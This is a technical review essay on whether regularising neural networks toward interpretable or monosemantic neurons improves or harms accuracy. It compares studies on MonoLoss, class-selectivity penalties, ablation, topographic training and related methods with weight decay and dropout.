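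Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, also work on frozen networks. Their autoencoders keep only the few largest activations for each picture, and a new penalty shrinks the activations ranked just below these. In one case this raised the average MonoScore from 0.346 to 0.474 without making reproduction less accurate.

Such results don't show whether interpretability regularises a network, because they come from improving a tool for post hoc interpretation while leaving the network unchanged.

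### Fine-tuning the network with MonoLoss

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used MonoLoss to change the networks themselves. They fine-tuned two already trained networks, ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP, to minimise the classification loss plus λ times MonoLoss.

Applying the loss to the existing last layer failed because the network overfitted to a fixed subset of pictures that kept the score high. They avoided this by inserting a new linear layer just before the classifier and applying the loss to its output. The loss still affects the layers below through the gradient, but the neurons it makes purer are those in the new layer.

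The best accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.34% to 80.93% for ResNet-50 and from 78.45% to 78.52% for CLIP. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 percentage points. Training took about 1% longer on ImageNet.

These results are for the best of four values of λ. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the other three gave 80.25%, 80.29% and 80.31%, slightly below the network without MonoLoss. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and a gain of 0.17 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to 17 pictures out of 10,000. I think the penalty did no harm to accuracy, but I wouldn't conclude that it helped. Training already included weight decay, a standard regulariser, so any real gains were in addition to its effect, but the researchers did not compare the penalty with simply increasing weight decay. As with Concept-Monitor, training ResNet-50 also relied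 on an outside model, CLIP, for the similarities.

The neurons in the new layer looked purer with MonoLoss. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues ranked the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 by their score. Without MonoLoss, the eleventh-ranked neuron fired on 2,837 pictures, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. With MonoLoss, the one ranked eleventh fired on only 73, and the examples shown were all horses.

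But CIFAR-10's test set alone contains 1,000 horses, so this neuron misses at least nine in ten of them. MonoScore can't detect this because it averages only over the pictures that activate the neuron. A neuron that fires on a handful of nearly identical horses can therefore outscore one that fires on every horse. IoU would penalise the missed horses. An engineer who labelled the neuron "horse" and assumed there was no horse whenever it didn't fire would miss most horses.

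### Training a language model alongside its autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can also shape a network if they train at the same time as the network does. In one experiment, researchers trained a very small version of GPT-2, a language model, to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. The model had 4 layers and a width of 64. They placed a sparse autoencoder before and after every layer and added the autoencoders' losses to the model's own:

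$$L = L_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\left(\frac{L^{\,i}_{\text{reconstruct}}}{\lVert X_i\rVert} + L^{\,i}_{\text{sparsity}}\right)$$

where N is the number of autoencoders and X_i holds the activations that the ith one has to describe. The penalty is low when a few active units suffice to describe the model's activations accurately. Dividing by the size of the activations removes an easy way to cheat, since a model that shrank all its activations would otherwise shrink the error as well.

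The autoencoders used in this training are a poor test of the model, because they and the model adapted to each other. The researchers therefore trained new autoencoders on the finished models. They compared ten pairs of models, one in each pair trained with the penalty and one without, and measured how much worse each model predicted text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations. At the same level of sparsity, the penalty made this drop in performance smaller in most layers, though less consistently in the third.

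The models trained with the penalty also predicted slightly better on their own, which suggests that the penalty limited overfitting. However, the model was tiny, and the dataset was so small that training went over it many times. Large language models are trained on far more text and have less opportunity to overfit it. The researchers chose strong penalties to make the effect visible, and found that even stronger ones made predictions worse.

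Unlike the filter loss, this penalty doesn't favour individual neurons. A concept can lie along any direction in the layer, as long as few directions are active at once. The model could also merge several concepts into one unit, so a good description with few units doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning. The researchers saw no sign of such merging in the units they examined.

### Neurons on a grid

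Topographic training takes its inspiration from the brain, where neighbouring cells in the visual system often do related work. It lays a layer's neurons out on a two-dimensional grid and penalises differences between the weights of neighbours:

$$L_{\text{topo}}=\alpha\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of adjacent neurons. If two neighbours have weights (1, 2) and (1, 0), the pair adds 4α to the loss.

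In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) tested whether this makes a network more interpretable and found that it did not make neurons more monosemantic. They trained vision transformers, which are image networks that don't rely on convolution, on 100 ImageNet classes, with three networks at each of three penalty strengths.

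For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 neurons that fired most strongly on it. They then copied those neurons' activations from a picture of the class into the network while it processed a picture of something else, and measured how much the output changed. Without the penalty, the output changed 1.68 times as much as when they copied the activations of 16 random neurons. With the strongest penalty, it changed 2.79 times as much. The penalty therefore gave a small set of neurons more control over each class, which should make the class easier to edit.

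The penalty hardly changed the individual neurons. Ranka and colleagues scored each neuron by how unevenly its activation was distributed over the classes, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (a single class). The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

A penalty ten times weaker raised the ratio to 2.27 and left accuracy at 61.4%. At that strength, however, the 16 neurons were not measurably closer together on the grid than in the ordinary network, so something other than their position must explain at least this part of the effect. The evidence for the stronger penalty is also weaker than it first appears. Comparing the three networks' averages gives p = 0.082, although the difference is highly significant when every class in every network is counted as a separate observation.

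If the result holds up, engineers don't need dog neurons to get one of their promised benefits, the ability to edit "dog". They could edit it through a small set of neurons that each also respond to other things, at the risk of changing how the network handles those things. Ranka and colleagues caution that their monosemanticity score uses only the 100 classes, so it could have missed neurons that came to respond more selectively to a texture or a body part.

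## The case against: good networks do not need one neuron per concept

Critics of concept neurons point out that each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, so it can pick up "dog" from a mixture of 200 neurons as easily as from one. On this view, accuracy depends on the information in the whole layer, and a dog neuron helps the person inspecting the network but may make the network less accurate.

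Giving each concept its own neuron may use more neurons than necessary. Ten classes would need ten neurons, but four neurons that are either on or off can form 16 patterns, enough to give every class a different one. A neuron reserved for dogs is also inactive on every picture without a dog, whereas a neuron that fires for fur, or for a mixture of features that has no name, can help to recognise several classes.

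Meta AI (2020) compares focusing on single-concept neurons to studying a car's exhaust to find out how the car moves. The exhaust is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. The argument is that if researchers can train networks to recognise cats well without cat neurons, then cat neurons are the wrong place to look for an explanation.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment shows that accuracy doesn't require readable neurons. Rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer removed 80% of the concepts that had matched a neuron, but a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same answers as the original. They conclude that a network's ability to tell things apart neither requires interpretability nor inevitably produces it.

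It doesn't follow that readable neurons make a network perform worse, because the same argument works in reverse. If a layer holds "dog" and "cat" in two perpendicular directions that lie between the neurons' axes, rotating them onto two neurons also leaves performance unchanged. Moreover, training itself produced the network with more concept detectors, and the researchers rotated it afterwards.

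Critics can point to batch normalisation, a popular training technique that rescales each neuron's activations. Bau and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but made the neurons much less interpretable, perhaps because the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Morcos and colleagues found that it also lowered class selectivity in networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though each neuron carried more information about the classes in total. The neurons became somewhat informative about several classes instead of very informative about one. But batch normalisation changes training in many ways, so these results don't show that losing selective neurons helped.

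### Switching neurons off

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective neurons matter more than others by removing neurons one at a time and comparing the damage with each neuron's selectivity. In a small network trained on MNIST, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective neuron tended to do less damage. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective neurons again mattered no more than the rest.

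They also found that good networks depend little on any small group of neurons. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with various settings, then removed more and more neurons from each. The networks that held up best were usually the most accurate on new images, with a correlation of 0.914. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were much more fragile. Their employer, DeepMind (2018), concluded that researchers should explain the role of all neurons, including those that are hard to interpret.

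*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* replies that overall accuracy can hide large losses on single classes. In an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place, removing a neuron that fires on beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

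The two studies' measurements agree. In the AlexNet too, the more class-selective neurons did less damage to overall accuracy when removed, but more to the class that suffered most. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some neurons were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. So an engineer who wants to edit "bedroom" has reason to care about the bed neuron, even though it matters little to overall accuracy.

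The network also relied on neurons other than the bed neuron to recognise bedrooms. Removing the five neurons that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. Each class therefore depended on a small group of neurons, rather than on a single neuron or equally on the whole layer.

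Ablation can't settle whether networks need selective neurons. If a network has 15 dog neurons, removing one does little harm even if dog neurons are essential. If removing a neuron does harm, that may only be because the rest of the network adapted to it during training. A network trained without such a neuron might have found another solution that works just as well. To test whether networks need selectivity, researchers have to change it during training.

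### Training for and against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding class selectivity to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c\log\hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, where y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. The second term contains μ_SI, the class selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many neurons don't dominate. This average leaves out the output layer, which has to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

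Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α = −1 and an average selectivity of 0.35, the selectivity term adds 0.35 to the loss. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13, about as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.57.

They trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-20 and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They ran every setting 20 times from different random starting points. All the networks used weight decay, a standard regulariser, so any gain was in addition to its effect.

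On Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity improved accuracy. With α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Every strength from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a significant gain. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed no such gain, but they could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy. In ResNet-20, selectivity could fall about 2.5-fold without affecting accuracy, and a roughly 20-fold fall lowered accuracy by about 2 points. VGG-16 lost half a point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its usual level, and about one point at a tenth.

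Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell significantly at every strength tested, from α = 0.1 up, and was about 25% at α = 5. A penalty of the same size didn't have this effect, which suggests that accuracy fell not just because a strong extra term pulled training away from the task. At a strength of 2, networks penalised for selectivity were about 6 points more accurate than networks rewarded for it. Both networks on CIFAR-10 also got worse when selectivity rose.

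Meta AI suggests that networks ordinarily learn as much selectivity as they can without harming performance. This fits the results on CIFAR-10 better than those on Tiny ImageNet, where ordinary training produced more selectivity than was best for accuracy.

Rewarding selectivity in ResNet-20 produced many dead neurons, which output zero for every picture and can't recover because ReLU gives them no gradient. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether these neurons caused the harm by replacing ReLU with a version that has a nonzero slope for negative inputs. This got rid of the dead neurons, but accuracy still collapsed.

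A neuron can also get a perfect selectivity index by firing on ten cat pictures and nothing else. Such rare firing doesn't explain the accuracy lost at lower α. At α = 0.7, ResNet-20's accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, though most of its neurons still fired on more than 80% of pictures. At higher α, more neurons stopped firing on most pictures, and a second measure of selectivity, the share of a neuron's most activating pictures that belong to one class, no longer rose consistently with α. The most extreme results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weaker evidence about neurons that really specialise.

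Meta AI reports that networks with less class selectivity classified blurred and noisy pictures more accurately, but were easier to fool with deliberately altered ones. Someone worried about attackers might therefore accept lower accuracy on clean pictures in exchange for more selectivity.

### Did the selectivity just move?

A network can satisfy the penalty on selective neurons and still be selective, by representing a concept such as "dog" as a direction that combines several neurons. If it did, the experiment would show only that the direction doesn't have to line up with a single neuron.

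Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only rotated the activations. They used canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations when comparing two sets of activations, so the distance between a layer and a rotated copy of it is zero. Networks trained in the same way still differ somewhat because of their random starting points, so the distances between them served as a baseline. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, penalised networks would have been about as far from ordinary ones as from each other. They were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength in ResNet-20, and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet-18.

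This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the axes, but it doesn't show that the class selectivity had disappeared. The researchers therefore searched each layer for the rotation that made its activations most class-selective, and measured the selectivity on images they hadn't used in the search. The stronger the penalty, the less selectivity they could recover, so the penalty had suppressed selectivity along other directions too.

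The suppression was incomplete. The best rotation always recovered more selectivity than the neurons had, and in the last two convolutional layers the amount it recovered hardly depended on the penalty. This is expected close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes. An engineer could probably still find a direction for dogs there, but would have to search for it.

### Classes and other concepts

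Class selectivity is a poor measure of how well a neuron matches a concept. The fur neuron in the earlier example fires for five furry animals out of ten classes and has an index of 0.38. To reach an index of 1, it would have to stop responding to four of the five animals. Rewarding class selectivity therefore discourages the kind of neuron that a concept regulariser for "fur" is meant to create. Penalising class selectivity still allows neurons that respond to grass, stripes or the colour blue, because these appear in many classes.

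Both measures of selectivity in the experiments by Leavitt and Morcos use classes, so the results are strong evidence against giving each neuron its own class but much weaker evidence against giving it its own concept. Morcos and colleagues had already cautioned that their results might not apply to neurons selective for other features, because they hadn't measured those.

When Bau and colleagues reused the last convolutional layer of various networks to recognise 40 human actions, the networks with more object detectors tended to do better. Morcos and colleagues object that the networks differed in size and depth. A bigger network may have more detectors and also be more accurate. The most accurate network in the comparison, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on places.

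The AlexNet ablations avoid the problem of size because they compare neurons within one network. Removing a neuron that matched a concept well tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, but this relationship was weaker than the one for class selectivity. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* interprets this as a sign that concept neurons spread their contribution over many classes, as a neuron that detects fur would.

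Neurons selective for simpler features may also be useful. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita, which found that networks with more neurons selective for edge orientation did better on new images, and that ablating these neurons hurt performance more than ablating less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos point out that edge orientation is a much less abstract property than class.

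A direct test would raise and lower concept matching in the same network, as these experiments did with class selectivity. Concept-Monitor's penalty comes closer than they do to rewarding concepts, and it raised accuracy by 0.85 points in ResNet-18. But that is one small gain in one direction, with help from CLIP. (Later studies of monosemantic neurons and performance appear under "Does it improve accuracy more than ordinary regularisers do?")

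### Early and late layers

A supporter of dog neurons could also object that the selectivity term acted on every convolutional layer. A neuron in the first layer sees only a tiny patch of the picture, so nobody expects it to recognise dogs. Even if the early layers of a ResNet-18 could recognise Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, they have only 64 neurons each, too few to give every class its own.

Leavitt and Morcos tested this by applying the term to only the first three or only the last three layers of their two ResNets. Rewarding selectivity in the first three reduced accuracy immediately, which fits the objection. But rewarding it in the last three did too, in both networks, so the pressure on early layers can't explain all of the harm.

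The same test weakens the case for removing selectivity. Penalising it in the last three layers raised ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best, and lowered ResNet-20's. Penalising it in the first three layers improved ResNet-18's accuracy and did little or no harm to ResNet-20's. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. A designer who wants dog and cat neurons should therefore put them near the output, though even there accuracy fell when the regularisation term raised selectivity above its usual level.

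### Larger networks

All three networks in these experiments were small image classifiers, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for other tasks. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, used the same regularisation term on ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty at the fifth pass over the data had little effect on final accuracy.

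Selectivity follows a similar timetable in ordinary training. It rises sharply in all layers during the first pass, then drops within three to five passes in the early and middle layers but stays high in the last block of layers. In ablation tests, removing class-selective neurons from the early and middle layers likewise generally did more damage in the first passes than later, although removing random neurons was always more damaging. In the last block, removing the selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

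Ranadive and colleagues speculate that a network at the start of training behaves almost like a single linear step, so the late layers can use class information from the early layers as a crude shortcut. In support of this, they found that activations in early and late layers were much more similar in the first passes than afterwards. They don't know how the shortcut helps the network learn.

This complicates the comparison with a car's exhaust, because class-selective neurons in the early layers seem to be useful for a short time before becoming largely dispensable. The study also casts doubt on the gain on Tiny ImageNet, since suppressing selectivity from the start harmed the larger network. The finding that a trained network needs little class selectivity outside its last layers has carried over to the larger network, but the evidence that extra selectivity does harm still comes only from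 the small networks.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision, without changing how the models trained. They ran the same inputs through two independently trained models and looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match. Untrained networks had hardly any.

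The number of Rosetta neurons grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as

$$R = c\,N^{k}, \qquad k \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where c depends on the models compared. With k = 0.6, doubling the neurons multiplies the Rosetta neurons by about 1.5, so their share falls by about a quarter. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. Over that range, the same k would give about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but only a fifth of their original share. The Rosetta neurons also became more selective and more often monosemantic in larger models, while the growing majority of other neurons stayed mixed.

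Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition among features for a limited number of neurons. A feature that greatly improves the model's predictions gets a neuron mostly to itself, and these features tend to be the same across models. Less important features share neurons, in combinations that differ between models. As the model grows, more features get their own neurons, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster.

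Large networks form single-purpose neurons without being trained to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such neurons are only a convenience for the reader. But these neurons are a shrinking minority, and the models work well with most of their neurons mixed. If the explanation is right, how much a concept regulariser harms performance should depend on which concepts it covers. Reserving neurons for a few important concepts would change little about what the network learns, while reserving them for thousands of minor ones would take space from features that now share neurons. Dravid and colleagues only observed trained models, so this prediction still needs an experiment that adds the penalty and measures the loss.

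## Does it improve accuracy more than ordinary regularisers do?

The claim that a concept penalty improves accuracy can mean that it beats having no regulariser, that it beats a standard one such as weight decay, or that it improves a network that already has one. One of these can be true when another is false. Suppose a network gets 70% right with no regulariser, 74% with well-tuned weight decay, 73% with a concept penalty and 74.1% with both. The penalty then improves accuracy by 3 points when used alone, but that is 1 point less than weight decay achieves, and adding it to weight decay gains only 0.1 points.

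Several of the experiments described so far, including those by Leavitt and Morcos, added the new term to training that already used weight decay. They test whether the term improves accuracy at one particular strength of weight decay. If that strength was too low, almost any extra regularisation might raise accuracy, including more weight decay.

### Why concept labels could help or hurt

In multi-task learning, one network learns several related tasks at once, so its lower layers must serve all of them. Around 1990 the computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa described a more general version of this idea. He used "hint" to mean any known fact about the right answers beyond the training examples, for instance that a dog's mirror image is still a dog. A hint helps by ruling out networks that fit the training examples but contradict the fact.

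Concept labels can act as hints even when they add nothing about any single picture. In the bird data of Koh and colleagues, all photographs of a species share the same 112 attributes, so the attributes add no information about a training photograph beyond its species label. They do add 22,400 facts about how the 200 species resemble each other, such as which ones have black wings. Adding a concept loss without a bottleneck still raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

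A penalty can also rule out good networks, such as those that recognise crows through a mixture of features without names. A linear model shows when this cost outweighs the benefit. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise with variance σ², and the inputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the training data. After fitting on n examples, each weight has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so the total error is

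$$E_{\text{none}} = \frac{d\sigma^2}{n}$$

Weight decay multiplies all the fitted weights by a factor c between 0 and 1. This reduces the error from noise to c²E_none but adds an error of (1 − c)²S, where S is the sum of the squares of the true weights. With the best choice of c, the total is

$$E_{\text{decay}} = \frac{S\,E_{\text{none}}}{S + E_{\text{none}}}$$

Now suppose concept labels reveal k directions that carry a share ρ of S, and the model uses only those directions. It has k weights to learn instead of d, but it loses everything the concepts leave out:

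$$E_{\text{concept}} = \frac{k\sigma^2}{n} + (1-\rho)S$$

The table gives the errors for 100 inputs and 10 concepts, with σ² and S both equal to 1.

| Training examples | No regulariser | Best weight decay | Concepts carry all of S | Concepts carry 90% of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

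If the concepts are complete, training neurons to recognise them improves accuracy more than weight decay does at every training-set size. If the concepts miss a tenth of what matters, this holds only up to about 790 training examples. Beyond that, weight decay is better, because more data reduces the noise but can't replace the missing tenth.

A softer method, which keeps all the model's inputs and applies weight decay only outside the concept directions, does better. Its errors in the 90% case are 0.19, 0.057 and 0.0093, lower than with weight decay alone at every dataset size, though the advantage shrinks from 0.31 to almost nothing as the data grows. With ten random directions in place of real concepts, the error at 100 examples is 0.55, slightly worse than with weight decay alone. So concept labels should help most when examples are scarce and the concepts matter to the task.

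Real networks also need spare capacity. Reserving 112 neurons takes up 44% of a layer with 256 neurons but only 5% of a layer with 2,048. How much this hurts performance depends on how the network would otherwise have used those neurons.

None of these formulas requires a concept to lie along a single neuron's axis. The benefit comes from knowing the concepts' directions, and a direction that mixes 200 neurons would work just as well. The theory therefore supports using concept labels, but it doesn't show that giving each concept its own neuron adds any benefit.

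### What standard regularisers do to neurons

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognise places with and without dropout, a standard regulariser that needs no concept labels. With dropout, accuracy was about 50.0% instead of 49.2%, and the last convolutional layer had more neurons that matched objects and fewer that matched textures. Dropout could plausibly have made neurons less readable, since a concept that is spread over many neurons survives when some of them switch off.

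But the dropout was in the fully connected layers near the output, while the researchers examined neurons in a convolutional layer below them. The experiment therefore shows how dropout affects the layers beneath it, but not whether the neurons it switches off during training share concepts. Three repeat runs with dropout gave similar accuracy and numbers of detectors, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the comparison used only one network without dropout.

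Batch normalisation also raised accuracy slightly, but it made the neurons much less readable. Bau and colleagues suggested that this happens because it lets the axes rotate during training, but they did not test this. They also called for ways to keep its benefits without losing readable neurons, which Chen and colleagues' concept whitening attempts to do.

In another variant, Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of neurons in the last convolutional layer. That layer then matched many more concepts, but accuracy fell by half a point. Across these three changes, readability and accuracy rose together once and moved in opposite directions twice. A rise in either is therefore weak evidence of a rise in the other.

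### Accuracy when a readable neuron fires

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked for a link between readability and accuracy within single networks. For each neuron, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs on which the neuron fired. They then compared this accuracy with how well they could describe the neuron.

Their descriptions could combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "water or river, and not blue". They scored each description by its IoU with the neuron's activations. For the image network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, they allowed up to ten concepts per description. The higher a neuron's description scored, the more accurate the network tended to be when that neuron fired, with a correlation of 0.31.

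The relationship was reversed in a language network that judged whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was −0.60, so the network did worse when its more describable neurons fired. Many of these neurons had learned shortcuts. One fired when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". Another fired when the two sentences shared most of their words. Mu and Andreas argue that if a short rule about words describes a neuron well, the neuron is probably too simple for the task.

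A concept regulariser could make a network worse at this language task. The word "sleeping", for example, often appears in contradictions in the training data. If the designer rewarded neurons for matching such words, the network might rely on them even more. Its neurons would then be readable, but it would make more mistakes on sentences where those words don't indicate a contradiction. The regulariser is useful only if the task requires reasoning with the concepts it rewards.

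The positive result for images is limited evidence that training neurons to recognise single concepts, such as dogs, improves accuracy. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation between neurons. Some kinds of place may also be both easy to recognise and easy to describe, in which case readable neurons would accompany good accuracy without causing it. The correlation was also weaker when Mu and Andreas limited descriptions to single concepts, which are what a concept regulariser would reward.

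### Training against monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that networks improve when they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They observed that switching off a neuron that responds to French text hurt a small language model more than a large one, and took this to suggest that large models do well partly because they rely less on such neurons. If so, discouraging these neurons in a small model might give it some of the advantages of a larger one.

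To find these neurons without concept labels, they score each activation z by how far it lies from the neuron's average:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

where z̄ is the neuron's mean activation and S² here is its variance. A neuron that fires at 1 on 1% of inputs and is otherwise at 0 has a score of 99 when it fires. A neuron that fires at 1 on half the inputs has a score of 1.

This formula measures rarity, so the first neuron scores 99 whether it fires only on dogs or on a mixture of dogs and jets. A neuron that responds to one common concept, such as sky, gets a low score even though it is monosemantic. A penalty based on this score therefore discourages rare, strong responses, which is only loosely related to discouraging single meanings.

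Wang and colleagues also found that simply suppressing a neuron can cause training to increase its activation. Suppose a neuron usually has an activation of 1 but reaches 7 for cats. Subtracting 6 means the next layer receives 1, but the network then does worse on cats, so training pushes the neuron's activation from 7 towards 8. Their method, reverse deactivation, passes on 8 minus the activation instead. The next layer still receives 1, but training can raise that value only by lowering the neuron's activation towards 6.

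The method was applied while fine-tuning existing models. BERT, an early language model, improved its average on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 once the method's settings were tuned. More than two fifths of the 0.9-point gain after tuning came from one of the nine scores. Three image transformers with 28 to 88 million parameters gained 0.1 to 0.3 points on ImageNet with tuned settings. On rainfall forecasts from radar, the squared error fell from 309.96 to 309.94 before tuning and to 298.16 after it.

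The rainfall results show how much the comparison depends on tuning. The unmodified models mostly kept their original settings, so the tuned models had an advantage. Wang and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant, but they mainly compared their method with the unmodified models and with simpler ways of suppressing neurons. More dropout or weight decay might have produced gains just as large.

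### A comparison with dropout

In a follow-up paper, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) compared a penalty of this kind directly with dropout. They trained Pythia language models of three sizes from scratch and penalised the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in the two middle layers. They used the logarithm of each neuron's squared distance from the mean as the penalty, because the original score sometimes gave unstable gradients. The penalty added 1.5% to the largest model's training time.

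They tested the models on ARC-Challenge and SciQ, which have science questions, and PIQA, which has questions about everyday physical situations. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Model size | Examples in prompt | Ordinary training | With dropout | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0 | 46.7% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
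| 70 million parameters | 5 | 39.1% | 39.3% | 40.9% |
| 410 million parameters | 0 | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 410 million parameters | 5 | 44.2% | 44.1% | 44.8% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0 | 56.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 5 | 46.7% | 46.8% | 47.1% |

The penalty beat dropout in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other, but dropout was a weak baseline here. The researchers tried only one dropout rate, 0.2, and trained the models for a tenth of the usual number of steps, which is less than one pass through the data. A model that rarely trains on the same text twice has little chance to overfit, so a method for reducing overfitting, such as dropout, can't help much.

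Some of the test scores are also poor measures of what the models knew. ARC-Challenge questions nearly always have four options, so random guessing would get about 25%, and every ARC-Challenge score in the comparison was below that. All the models did better than chance on ARC-Easy, an easier set from the same collection, but there the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six cases. For the largest model, accuracy without examples in the prompt fell from 52.2% to 50.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps on harder tasks because monosemantic neurons act like memorised facts. That could be right, but ARC-Easy gives a clearer measurement for models this weak, and the penalty mostly lowered accuracy on it.

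It is also uncertain whether the penalty hit the intended neurons. The researchers defined a "false killing rate", the share of penalties that fall on a neuron when the input doesn't contain the feature it responds to most. With the top 1% penalised in the smallest model, the rate was 5.2% for texts in different human languages but 67% for texts in different programming languages. They attribute the second figure partly to a poor test collection. If it is even roughly right, the penalty often suppressed a neuron's response to some feature other than the one it responds to most.

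### Training for monosemanticity in language models

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. Using a measure based on neurons' weights, they found that monosemanticity rose and fell as model size increased. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. They also note that such comparisons are unreliable because models of different sizes can differ in other ways.

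They prefer to compare versions of a single model. Their experiments used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the one people preferred. DPO by itself raised their measures of monosemanticity, mainly in the earlier layers, so they added a penalty meant to raise them further:

$$L_{\text{dec}} = \lVert ZZ^{T} - I\rVert_F^2$$

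Each row of Z holds the activations for one input, rescaled to length 1. ZZᵀ holds the cosine similarity of every pair of inputs, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty sums the squared similarities between different inputs. For two inputs with a similarity of 0.8, the penalty is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28.

Yan and colleagues compared this penalty with a standard regulariser, the L1 penalty, as few other studies have. They tested three Llama models on three kinds of behaviour and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer was acceptable. On average across the nine combinations, 46% of answers passed with DPO alone, 47% with the L1 penalty and 54% with the new penalty. The new penalty beat L1 in eight of the nine. L1 was slightly ahead on the toxicity test with Llama 3, at 58% against 57%, although Yan and colleagues claim that the new penalty beat it in every setup.

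These scores don't measure accuracy. In the toxicity test, GPT-3.5 marked answers down for hedging, so a chat model that replied to an offensive prompt with an apology could fail. The results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty. A fair comparison would tune the L1 penalty over the same layers and strengths.

The penalty also doesn't depend on whether each input has its own neuron. Suppose two inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each activates a different neuron. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both neurons now respond to both inputs. The cosine similarity is zero in both cases, so the penalty is the same. Yan and colleagues did observe more uneven activations in the deeper layers, which suggests that fewer neurons were active at once, but the loss doesn't require this.

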